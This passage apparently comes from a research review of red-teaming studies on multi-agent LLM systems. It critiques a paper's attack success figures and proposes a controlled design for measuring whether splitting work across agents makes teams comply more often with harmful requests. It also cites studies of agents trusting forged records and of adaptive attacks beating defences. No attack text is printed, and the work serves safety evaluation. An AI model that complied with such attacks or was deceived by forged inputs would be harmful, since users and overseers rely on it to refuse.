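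The paper's combined success rate of 4.2% also needs correcting, because averaging the last row over the 14 kinds of attack gives about 3.2%. More seriously, the attacks didn't adapt to the new defences. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A model's output depends only on the text it receives, so the number of agents can't affect it directly. Adding agents can weaken a system only through other changes, such as new role prompts, more attempts, or information that reaches one agent but not another. To measure these effects separately, researchers could keep the model, tools, tasks and total amount of text the same in every set-up and test one change at a time.

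| Set-up | What is new |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools, allowed one attempt | – |
| The same agent, with as many model calls as a team would make | More chances to comply |
| The same agent, playing each of the team's roles in turn | Role prompts |
| A team in which every agent reads everything | Messages labelled as coming from other agents |
| A team in which each agent reads only its own part | Divided information |

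If *R₁* to *R₅* are the attack success rates of the five set-ups, the whole difference between the team and the single agent splits into four parts:

*R₅ − R₁ = (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) + (R₅ − R₄)*

The parts always add up to the total, but their sizes could depend on the order of the changes. In the web-agent experiment, acting one step at a time made a difference only after the request had been put in the system prompt. Researchers would therefore need to try more than one order. They would also need harmless versions of the tasks, as in AgentHarm, to tell whether a team complies more often or is just better at completing tasks.

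Such a test would need about 380 requests per set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, if it used different requests for each set-up. Using the same requests throughout would reduce that number, but ten requests, or even the 72 in *Evil Geniuses*, would probably still be too few.

Several experiments cover parts of this design. Chiang and colleagues added components in order but did not go beyond one agent. The list of subtasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* comes close to separating the effect of dividing instructions from the effect of having other agents, though for a different kind of danger. Wang and Mannby measured belief in forged records rather than refusal. They mainly paired a strong orchestrator with a weaker sub-agent, but in their control with an equally strong sub-agent, delegation added almost no errors.

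Two tests come closest to isolating how adding an agent affects refusal. Ying and colleagues' experiment included pairs of identical models, although the delegating agent received an extra prompt. Liu and colleagues tested reworded requests with and without a planner. In both tests, adding an agent sometimes made the system safer. The comparison of ChatDev with GPT-3.5 alone isolates the effect much less well because it changed several things at once.
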